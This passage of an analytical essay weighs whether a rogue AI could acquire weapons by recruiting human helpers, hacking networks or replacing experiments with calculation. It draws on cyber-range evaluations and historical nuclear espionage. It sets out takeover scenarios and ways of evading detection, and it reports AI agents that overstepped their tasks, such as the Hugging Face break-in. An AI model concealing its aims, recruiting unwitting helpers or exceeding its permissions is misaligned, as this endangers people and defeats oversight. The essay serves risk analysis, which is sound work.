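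But the surrender after Rotterdam depended on a great deal of physical power. Germany had bombers overhead, its army had been fighting inside the Netherlands for four days, and it was threatening other cities. The small number of deaths shows how little force an armed invader may have to use, but it doesn't show that an invader with only that much force could succeed. To win a surrender in the same way, an AI would first have to acquire something people feared as much as those bombers.

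The reply therefore shifts the question from acquiring weapons to gaining control. If the AI needs weapons to gain control, it still has to get hold of physical systems, obtain help and stay hidden while people can stop it, and it can't be as patient as it could be after winning. If it gains control without weapons, as in "AI 2027", it may not need to hack or experiment in secret.

A commenter on the article makes part of this objection, saying that loss of control "moves the goalpost" and that RAND deliberately limited its study to ways of causing extinction. But the commenter also thinks RAND overestimated how much further robots would have to develop, so one can accept the complaint about scope without accepting the whole study.

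The Observatory further objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. This criticism is fair, though the list of requirements partly answers it. The Observatory also says RAND assumed that a biological attack would need capable robots, when an AI could hire people. But the passages The Sociable quotes allow for either robots or human assistance, so the two sides are closer than the Observatory suggests. They differ on how easily an AI could get human help.

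### Impossible, or slow enough to notice

Some arguments in this debate claim that an AI could never acquire a weapon, while others claim only that it would do so slowly. Nobody would need to watch for attempts if the first claim were true, but if only the second is true, safety would depend on someone noticing an attempt and acting.

Very few of these writers argue that it is impossible. Vermeer's team began with a version of that claim, but concluded that extinction would be "immensely challenging" and did not rule it out. They firmly rejected nuclear war only as a cause of extinction, and their finding about launch safeguards applies only to the present. Kaveh comes closer, with "probably ever" in the title, but the essay calls extinction scenarios "highly unrealistic" for the foreseeable future, not impossible. One podcast guest in the study by Koçak and colleagues argued that the Earth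 lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI. That shortage might prevent an AI from covering the planet with machines, but not from making a single weapon.

*Contra EY* argues only that physical work would slow an AI down. Its author expects Yudkowsky's predictions to come true in the long run, once an AI has had time to do the research.

If the AI had to hide its work, a slow project would be much more likely to be discovered. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project has a 2 percent chance each month of attracting attention. It would have a 78 percent chance of going unnoticed for one year, a 9 percent chance for ten years, and less than one chance in a thousand for thirty. The dispute over trial and error matters so much because cutting the work from thirty years to one would turn a plan that was almost certain to be noticed into one that would probably stay secret.

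The calculation assumes that anyone who saw the work would find it suspicious, but *Contra EY* itself forecasts otherwise. It predicts that the AI would spend at least 30 years persuading people to let it run supply chains and complex experiments, supposedly to raise living standards, and would kill them when it no longer needed them. Everyone would be able to see the factories, but hardly anyone would recognise them as a threat.

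RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, describes a similar problem. Boudreaux and Moon, who also worked on the extinction study, modelled how groups might lose the power to make their own decisions. People could drop out of decisions, AI systems could in effect join the groups that make them, or an AI could choose which options people see. Each step might be reasonable and even convenient. Boudreaux warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose control. The model is about decisions rather than weapons, but it gives reason to doubt that a slow change would always be obvious.

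People may also notice a warning and do little about it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists seven indicators that people could lose control of an AI, such as the AI competently pursuing goals that nobody intended, and finds that all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research and working products. People can't use an indicator that is already present to decide when to act unless they have agreed beforehand how much of it is too much.

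Stopping a rogue AI could be very difficult if governments act late. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a follow-up to the extinction study, considers three emergency measures against an AI that has spread around the world: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt it. It concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that some could do enormous damage themselves, and that governments need to plan together before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

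Stopping a weapons project should usually be easier than stopping the AI behind it. A supplier can refuse an order, and the police can close a laboratory, without anyone finding every copy of a program. But refusing an order depends on someone recognising that something is wrong, and a technician who believes the work is for an ordinary company has no obvious reason to report it. Vermeer also recommends measures that would help against any attacker, such as reducing nuclear arsenals and improving surveillance for pandemics.

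## The case that it would work through people

People who hold the third view accept that making a weapon takes physical work, but they think an AI could get people to do it, including some who share its aim. The AI would then need no exotic science and, at first, no robots.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). By "defeat" he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thought AIs could do this even if they were no cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them.

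Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, and Karnofsky used this to estimate how many copies could run. Using figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

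Karnofsky compares these AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people even though they have no bodies here. The AIs could earn money and win human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. Those allies would officially own the AIs' property, which would make the danger hard for the authorities to recognise. He calls the details speculative and does not rely on any one of them.

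The argument assumes, as Karnofsky states, that the AIs would cooperate with one another against people. If even a few copies reported the rest, a population of 300 million would be harder to hide than a single AI. The extra copies could also supervise a great many technicians, but they could not do any physical work themselves.

### Helpers who don't know, and helpers who do

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, described how people might contribute to a catastrophe without realising it. He compared a misaligned AI to a corporation whose employees may not see the overall effect of what it does. A company told to maximise profit within the law may find loopholes, pollute, and lobby for weaker rules while most of its staff do ordinary jobs. Bengio also thought an AI without a robotic body could "wreak havoc"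 by manipulating people's minds.

Companies get thousands of people to contribute to harm that few of them would choose. But companies usually operate openly, and many survive exposure because what they did was legal or they could afford the fine. A secret weapons project would probably not survive exposure.

Some people might help an AI knowingly. In the simplest route to catastrophe in Bengio's essay, a person who wants to kill a large part of humanity builds an AI to do it. An AI that had reached the same aim on its own might look for such a person. Bengio notes that these people are fairly rare and generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe. An AI could offer them technical advice, but it would have to find them first, and some may already be known to the police.

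### How hired hands change the obstacles

Hiring people would solve some of the problems that physical work poses for an AI. An experienced biologist, for example, can often tell when a procedure has gone wrong.

Anyone who helped the AI could also ruin its plan. They might refuse, do the work badly, keep the money and disappear, tell a friend, or come under investigation for something else. Helpers who knew the aim would have the strongest reason to refuse, since they and their families might be among the victims. Keeping the aim secret would make helpers less likely to object, but also less able to spot mistakes, because they wouldn't know what the result was supposed to be.

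An AI might try to hide the purpose by giving each person a smaller part of the work, but this usually means involving more people. Take ten skilled helpers who each have a 5 percent chance of giving the project away. The chance that none of them does is about 60 percent. With 200 helpers who know much less and each have a 0.25 percent chance, it is still about 60 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that dividing the work improves secrecy only if each person's risk falls faster than the number of people grows. (They also assume that one leak exposes everything, whereas someone who reports an odd errand may know nothing about the rest.)

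The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that people can do secret work on a very large scale. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Even so, Soviet spies infiltrated it. The project also had guarded sites, wartime censorship and the authority of a government, none of which an AI in hiding would have.

### What AI agents have hired people to do

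AI agents have begun to hire people for physical tasks. In February 2026 Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where agents can do this. It now advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles and suggests jobs such as inspecting a storefront or collecting a package. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* lists requests to count pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and to play exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

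It is often unclear whether an AI or a person posted a job. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 jobs on the site about two weeks after it opened. About a third had come through software connections instead of the ordinary web page. One account wrote "I need a body" in a job for a designer to make a robot's shell. Another posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation, but a person may have set up the software and chosen the jobs.

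The typical job paid $25, and only 14 jobs required someone to be at a particular place. People had submitted nearly 30,000 applications, but requesters had filled only 0.8 percent of the openings. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes how a reporter tried to find work there and earned nothing. At that stage, many people were willing to work for an AI, but the site had produced little evidence that AIs could get them to do much work.

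By the end of May, more of the jobs were physical. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) studied 779 listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, and found that 48.5 percent asked for some action in the physical world. Only 72 listings, from 20 display names, had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and the labels do not prove that an AI acted alone.

In these studies, the site's February records listed 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including all those that had used software connections, so workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. This would help an AI stay hidden. But in May, requesters asked for photographs in 37 percent of listings and for proof of the worker's identity in 31 percent. An AI that can't visit the place where the work is done needs some such evidence that a person has done it, and that evidence creates records that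 investigators might find.

Screening might catch some harmful jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar found requests for fraud and impersonation, and wrote seven simple rules for spotting abuse. The rules flagged 52 jobs, of which only one was harmless. However, Mehta and Deshkumar tested the rules on the same jobs they had already classified by hand, and they warn that a more sophisticated requester could evade the rules. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, adds that filters have to check combinations of harmless-looking steps. A filter that checks each job separately could approve every part of a dangerous project.

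### AI agents as employers

Managing employees for months is a harder test than paying for an errand. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Luna hired two full-time workers. It advertised the jobs on an ordinary recruitment site and held the interviews with its camera off. According to Moneywise, one of the two had been wary because of AI scams.

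Luna did not manage its staff well. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it until Andon Labs told it to search its records. It then recommended firing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. People had also signed the shop's lease, legally employed its workers and approved significant purchases, so Luna had much more help than an AI in hiding could count on.

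These businesses give mixed evidence on whether an AI could pay its helpers from its own earnings. By August, Luna's shop had made sales but no profit, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Vending machines are simpler, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that he doubted humans could run one much better than the company's AI now does. But a different AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked it into giving away all its stock. People an AI hired for a weapons project might cheat it in the same way.

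Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that an AI running a small office shop was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, such as a brand of Dutch chocolate milk. AI agents have had more trouble judging what a particular workplace can use. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The agent then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

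Workers who correct an AI's mistakes learn what it is trying to do, and they may talk about it. Such talk is harmless in a café but would be a serious leak in a secret project. The Stockholm agent depended on staff who understood the goal and felt free to object, and an AI that hid its goal would get less of that help.

These jobs are far from skilled, secret work. Most are legal and simple, and mistakes do little harm. But they do show that an AI can find strangers and get them to work, which sceptics could once reasonably have doubted. Luna's mistakes are a poor guide to what a more advanced AI could do, since it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Anthropic has since released much stronger models. Those models should certainly make fewer ordering mistakes, but they could still hire someone who tells others about the work.

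### Replacing the people it depends on

Hired people could help an AI acquire a weapon, but they could not keep the AI running after it had killed everyone. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that to keep running without people, an AI would need machines that could supply its power, make its chips and repair one another.

Molecular nanotechnology is attractive in these stories because it would provide all this quickly and out of sight. Ordinary robots would be slower to build and easier to see, and the essay acknowledges that other countries might attack before the robots were ready. It considers chip factories the main difficulty and suggests construction might take about a year, far less than the 30 years in *Contra EY*, but offers little support for the one-year figure. It also expects the robotic economy would have to grow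 to about the size of today's world economy, and concedes that this could be difficult to hide.

The AI might not need all of industry right away. Solar panels can last for decades and many chips for years, so a few robots with salvaged equipment might keep the AI running after the electricity grid failed. It could then rebuild industry slowly, with nobody left to interfere. But the robots would have to find parts, fix one another and improvise in ruined buildings without human help. If they broke down faster than they could make repairs, the AI would stop working too.

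### Whether it could stay hidden, and whether it could wait

The three views disagree about how much difference human help would make. If an AI could recruit large numbers of people without anyone noticing, the need for physical work would delay it far less than Kaveh expects, and Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that its lack of a body matters little. If people soon noticed the recruitment, hired help would speed up the work but also make it easier to detect. The evidence from RentAHuman and Andon Labs can't show whether an AI could recruit people secretly, because neither was trying to hide that AIs were hiring.

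Karnofsky expects people to notice scattered incidents in which AIs cause trouble, but doubts that they would stop using AI because of them. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid doomed attacks and then rise up quickly when they see a real chance of winning. Barnett and colleagues are more hopeful that people would act on such incidents.

Secrecy would be easier for a patient AI. In Karnofsky's main scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while people give them a larger part in the economy, perhaps including robots and military equipment. They need few secret recruits because people build what the AIs need for ordinary commercial reasons. Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union partly in this way, using a party office to place supporters over several years. He took over an existing state, so he did not have to build one in secret.

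Waiting also has risks for an AI. Its developer might retrain it or replace it with a newer model, and other AIs might catch up. Karnofsky argues that rival AIs with different goals from ours could cooperate against us, but they might also expose one another. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months would have to recruit quickly, which would make it much easier to notice than one that could wait decades.

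## What breaking into computers can and cannot give

An AI with too little time to recruit people might try to steal what it needed. Research files, bank accounts and many laboratory machines are connected to networks, so it could try this remotely. Until 2026 there was little evidence on whether an AI could break into a well-built network without human help. The evidence is now much better, and most of it suggests that it could. The history of espionage is more useful than any test of AI for judging how much closer breaking in would bring it to a weapon.

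### Whether an AI could break in

The most informative tests come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and leaves a model to attack them. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts a month later.

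The Last Ones was an easy target. AISI had planted a way in and given the model access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how the model would do against good defences.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. This time AISI did not plant a way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2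 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. This limitation matters less for an AI acting on its own, which might no longer follow its safety training. However, its developer's filters and monitoring could still stop it while it ran on the developer's computers.

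Other test conditions would affect any attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. But the models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies', so it had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI describes the results as a lower bound.

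Testers disagree somewhat about how well defended a target these models can break into. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other things, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The testers may have meant different things by "hardened". A weapons laboratory would probably be harder to break into than either test network.

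Irregular also measured evasion, which AISI's test did not cover and which a secret project would badly need. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51 percent on evasion, even though it never beat Zero Energy and Astra beat it every time. These results suggest that AI systems are currently better at breaking into networks than at avoiding detection, but they come from only one set of challenges, and a later model may do much better.

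### Break-ins outside the simulations

AI systems have also reached real networks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents running OpenAI models broke into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. That month, models in AISI's cyber tests took unapproved actions against real people outside the tests, though AISI (2026) says these actions caused no real-world harm.

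Both incidents began with tasks that people had set, so neither is a clear case of an AI acting on its own. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes experts who disagree about whether OpenAI's agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, thinks it had merely cheated at its task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Hobbhahn's focus on unacceptable methods is useful here, since an AI could start gathering money or files without permission long before it had any hostile aim. AISI has since found that GPT-6 Astra makes unapproved attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

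Criminals are also using AI for break-ins. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses. Most victims of such attacks have much weaker defences than a nuclear laboratory.

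These skills will probably spread quickly. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027, and no developer will be able to monitor or switch off every copy.

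### What an intruder could gain

An intruder can gain data, money, computing power and control of equipment through a network connection, but physical goods cannot be transferred over one. For example, copying the inventory of a uranium store does not give the intruder any uranium.

The owner of stolen data may never notice the theft. But the thief may get an abandoned design, a version with errors, or results that make sense only to the people who produced them.

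Hackers can steal enough money to matter to a weapons programme. In February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. United Nations experts reported in 2024 that they were investigating suspected North Korean thefts worth about $3 billion over seven years, which reportedly helped to pay for the country's weapons. But North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, long before these thefts, and relied on reactors and plants it had spent decades building to make it. The stolen money supported an existing industry, which an AI in hiding would not have.

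Computing power would help an AI think for longer or run more copies of itself, and would also make the AI better at hacking. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving at hacking up to the largest amount of computing AISI allowed. An AI could therefore use one break-in to make the next more likely to succeed, although whoever pays for the hacked computers tends to notice when they run at full power.

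An AI looking for money or computing power could take them from almost anyone. Runs like those on Zero Energy cost $168 each, so a million dollars would pay for about 6,000. If only one in a hundred succeeded against real companies, the AI would still get into 60 of them. An AI looking for warhead designs could not try thousands of targets, because only a few organisations have such designs, and those organisations expect spies.

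Of the things an AI could gain by hacking, control of equipment seems closest to having a body. AISI's second test range, Cooling Tower, simulates a network with industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it at first, but the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in May. The NCSC's November 2026 statement *Cyber chief* warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

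But it is much easier to wreck a machine remotely than to make something useful with it. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Outside analysts think Iran had to replace about a thousand of them. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which both had excellent intelligence on the plant. Even so, control of the centrifuges could not have given the attackers a gram of enriched uranium. Iranian staff had installed the machines and supplied the material, and they would have noticed if someone had tried to take it away. (An automated laboratory would offer an intruder more, because its machines are meant to carry out varied instructions, but people still have to stock it and collect what it makes.)

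Hacking can sometimes help a thief obtain goods. Between 2011 and 2013, drug traffickers broke into computer systems at the port of Antwerp to find and release containers in which they had hidden drugs. They still had to send drivers to collect the containers, and police arrested several people. An AI would also need someone to collect the goods in person.

### How much an air gap protects

An air-gapped computer has no link to the outside, so an AI can't reach it remotely, however good the AI is at finding weaknesses in software.

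Air gaps can fail, because almost no organisation can keep a system completely shut off. Staff have to bring in new software, data and spare parts, and contractors come to do repairs. Either group may bring in something harmful, knowingly or not. Natanz had an air gap, but Stuxnet still got in. People also make mistakes about which systems are separate. The OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in was supposed to be isolated, and one expert told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should have found a way to air-gap it.

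To cross an air gap, an AI would therefore need help from a person, who might not know they were giving it. The difficulties of recruitment are greater here, because the few people who can enter air-gapped sites have usually gone through background checks, and their employers train them to report strange approaches.

Theft across an air gap is also harder than sabotage. A program can damage machines without contacting anyone, but stolen files have to get back out, so somebody has to cross the gap twice, or stay inside and find another way to pass the information on. An air gap is therefore a better defence against an AI that wants designs than Stuxnet might suggest.

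Governments themselves are now putting AI inside some of these places. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and still works on the American arsenal. An AI inside a classified system could read what its users gave it without breaking in. But the air gap would still separate it from the internet, and so from money, helpers and copies of itself elsewhere. The danger would come from what its users did on its advice, and they would have reasons to check that advice carefully.

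### Confirmed break-ins at sensitive institutions

Hackers have repeatedly got into organisations that work on nuclear weapons. In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in widely used Microsoft software to enter the systems of many organisations, including the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA, said the attack had affected "a very small number of systems" and that it was restoring them. Press reports at the time said the attackers were not known to have obtained classified information.

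An earlier intrusion had a similar outcome. In December 2020 the department disclosed that a large espionage campaign, which the American government later attributed to Russia, had reached its networks. It said its investigation had so far found the malicious software only on business networks, and that its essential national security work, including the NNSA's, was unaffected.

Biological research is generally more open, and its defences are weaker. In February 2021 the University of Oxford confirmed that hackers had broken into the computer systems of a structural biology laboratory whose scientists had been studying COVID-19. Forbes reported that the hackers had shown off access to the controls of machines used to prepare biological samples. The university said the intrusion had not affected any clinical research. Nobody has reported that the hackers made anything with the machines, and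 they seem to have wanted to sell their access.

These cases are imperfect evidence that ordinary office systems are easy to reach and the most secret ones are not. The victims made these statements while investigations were still going on, and a government that had lost a warhead design might never admit it. The attackers were also people, and an AI that could try every possible route at once, for months, might find a connection between the office systems and the secret ones that human hackers had missed.

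### What stolen designs have been worth

Two thefts from the last century suggest how much weapon designs would help an AI if it got them. Both involved insiders, and each thief gave the information to a government that badly wanted a bomb and could spend freely to get one.

The first was Soviet espionage on the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by June 1945, and other spies at the laboratory supplied information that helped confirm it. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, more than four years later. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress judged that espionage had sped up the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that it saved one to two years. Soviet scientists had a better bomb of their own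 design ready to test in 1951, which fits both estimates.

In August 1945, after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union took four years with the stolen design and would have taken five or six without it, so the theft saved between a fifth and a third of the time. Most of the remaining work was industrial. The country had to find and mine uranium and build reactors and chemical plants, which took the labour of hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners. Its first plutonium production reactor started only in June 1948, three years after Fuchs delivered the design.

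The stolen information also needed checking. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, suspected a trick, and the scientists repeated many of the measurements. An AI would face the same doubt about stolen files, especially if the owners might have planted false ones. It could check the calculations much faster, but it would have to trust the measurements or repeat them.

Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft came closer to the real bottleneck than stealing a bomb design would have, because it helped Pakistan produce fissile material. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. In December 1975 he went home with centrifuge designs and a list of companies that made the parts. Analysts usually say this saved Pakistan several years, but there is no firm figure. The saving could have been large, since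 the Dutch began their research in the 1950s and did not have pilot plants running until the early 1970s.

By most accounts, Pakistan still needed seven to ten years after Khan's return to produce weapons-grade uranium, which it first did between 1982 and 1985. During that time it built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, bought equipment across Europe, often under false pretences, and learned to keep the machines running. Western governments noticed some of the purchases and tightened their export controls. Khan also brought back experience of the work, including tacit knowledge that an AI could not count on finding in the files.

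Khan's later customers did much worse. From 1997 the Khan network sold Libya centrifuges and parts, followed by documents on how to make a bomb. When Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, it had enriched no uranium. It told international inspectors that it had nobody competent to evaluate the bomb documents. An AI would be much better at evaluating them, and could probably have told the Libyans what they had bought. But Libya was still far from a weapon after six years, even with oil money, land, a government's protection and a supplier willing to sell it the machines.

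A clever AI might have little use for a stolen bomb design. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few newly qualified physicists with no experience of weapons to design a nuclear bomb without using any secrets. They took less than three years, and weapons experts judged that their design would probably have worked. Access to secret designs would therefore save a superintelligence some effort, but its main obstacle would still be getting the fissile material.

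### What would still have to be done

Money may be more useful to an AI than secrets, because it can pay for physical work. It would help most in biology, where ordinary research uses much of the same equipment and supplies. In a nuclear programme, no honest supplier would sell the nuclear material to a stranger, and taking over a finished weapon would mean defeating a state's command and control as well as its computer security.

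Each theft also risks discovery. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and analysed it largely with its own AI. Companies investigate when they lose money or computing power, and investigators who traced the theft might find what the stolen resources were used for. An AI might do better to earn money honestly, which would be slower but would give no one a reason to investigate.

Even with ample funds, every relevant file and a rented laboratory whose staff asked no questions, an AI would still not know whether an untested design worked. The Soviet Union and Pakistan could copy things that others had already built. An AI developing something new would have no working example to copy, and would have to find out by calculation or experiment whether its design worked.

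## How far calculation can replace experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with people who expect physical work to hold an AI back mainly over how much it could work out by calculation instead of experiment. An AI that could predict test results well enough to skip nearly all laboratory tests would need a laboratory only briefly, to make a design it already knew would work. If it needed hundreds of tests, each building on the last, it would have to retain its helpers and maintain its cover story for months or years.

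Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to do some testing, so the two sides disagree about how much it would need. Several experiments in 2026 began to measure this. All had harmless aims, mostly making or designing proteins, and the AI worked openly with people's help.

### Why mathematics moved first

AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026. By August, they were solving several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems each month, including some that had stood for decades, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Anthropic noted that most of the recent AI discoveries had come in fields where checking an answer is relatively fast.

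Each step of a mathematical proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. An AI can therefore try a proof, find the mistake and try again thousands of times without a physical experiment, and each failure uses only computing time. Software can also be tested quickly, which may be one reason AI systems improved so fast at breaking into simulated networks.

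An AI can't check a claim about a living cell this way. It can calculate what a model of the cell predicts, but if the model leaves out something important, even a correct calculation will give the wrong answer. OpenAI, describing its work with Retro Biosciences, writes that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value. A higher score on these tests may not make a model more useful in the real world.

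Calculation can replace many experiments if people have already done similar ones. The protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over roughly half a century. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies heavily on computer simulation to judge whether its warheads would still work, but it carried out more than a thousand tests before it stopped. Both kinds of calculation are good because they build on a huge number of measurements. They would be much less reliable for something unlike anything people have measured.

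### A laboratory run by GPT-5

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5's task was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. It proposed a batch of recipes, machines mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch.

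This went on for six rounds over six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) reports more than 36,000 reactions in total. (Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different recipes in the six rounds and give the higher figure for the whole project.) The cheapest recipe made a gram of a standard test protein for $422, 40 percent less than the best earlier method, which cost $698.

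GPT-5 made few basic mistakes. Smith and colleagues found serious design flaws in only two of the 480 plates, the trays that held the recipes, although a checking program had already rejected designs the machines could not carry out. GPT-5 also suggested several useful ingredients before it had seen the paper by the previous record holders, who had used some of the same ones.

People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the machines, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the equipment. After the first round, they changed some of the ingredients because repeated tests of the same recipe gave inconsistent results. After the third, they improved the cell extract and the DNA that all the recipes used. They ran the small-tube tests behind the 40 percent figure by hand.

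Before the fourth round, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the previous record-holders' paper. The results then improved sharply, but the better extract and DNA arrived at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning. Some of it probably came from experiments the record-holders had already done.

The task suited this method unusually well because it meant optimising a known process. Scientists had been making proteins this way for years, so GPT-5 did not have to find out whether it was possible. The test protein glows, so a machine could measure how much of it each recipe had made, and GPT-5 could make progress through small, measurable improvements. Someone inventing a new device may get no useful signal until most of its parts work together.

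Even within the same process, success with one protein did not always carry over to others. When Smith and colleagues tried to make twelve other proteins with one of the best recipes, a standard test detected only six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its newer models would probably choose better recipes, but each mixture would take just as long to react.

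### What a hit rate measures

Protein design gives a more direct measure of how well AI systems can predict. Designers use computers to propose binders, which are proteins meant to attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. A laboratory then makes and tests them, and the hit rate is the share that attach.

Calculation has already replaced most of the physical search for protein binders. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) notes that early projects tested between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find binders, whereas recent methods find them among tens or hundreds.

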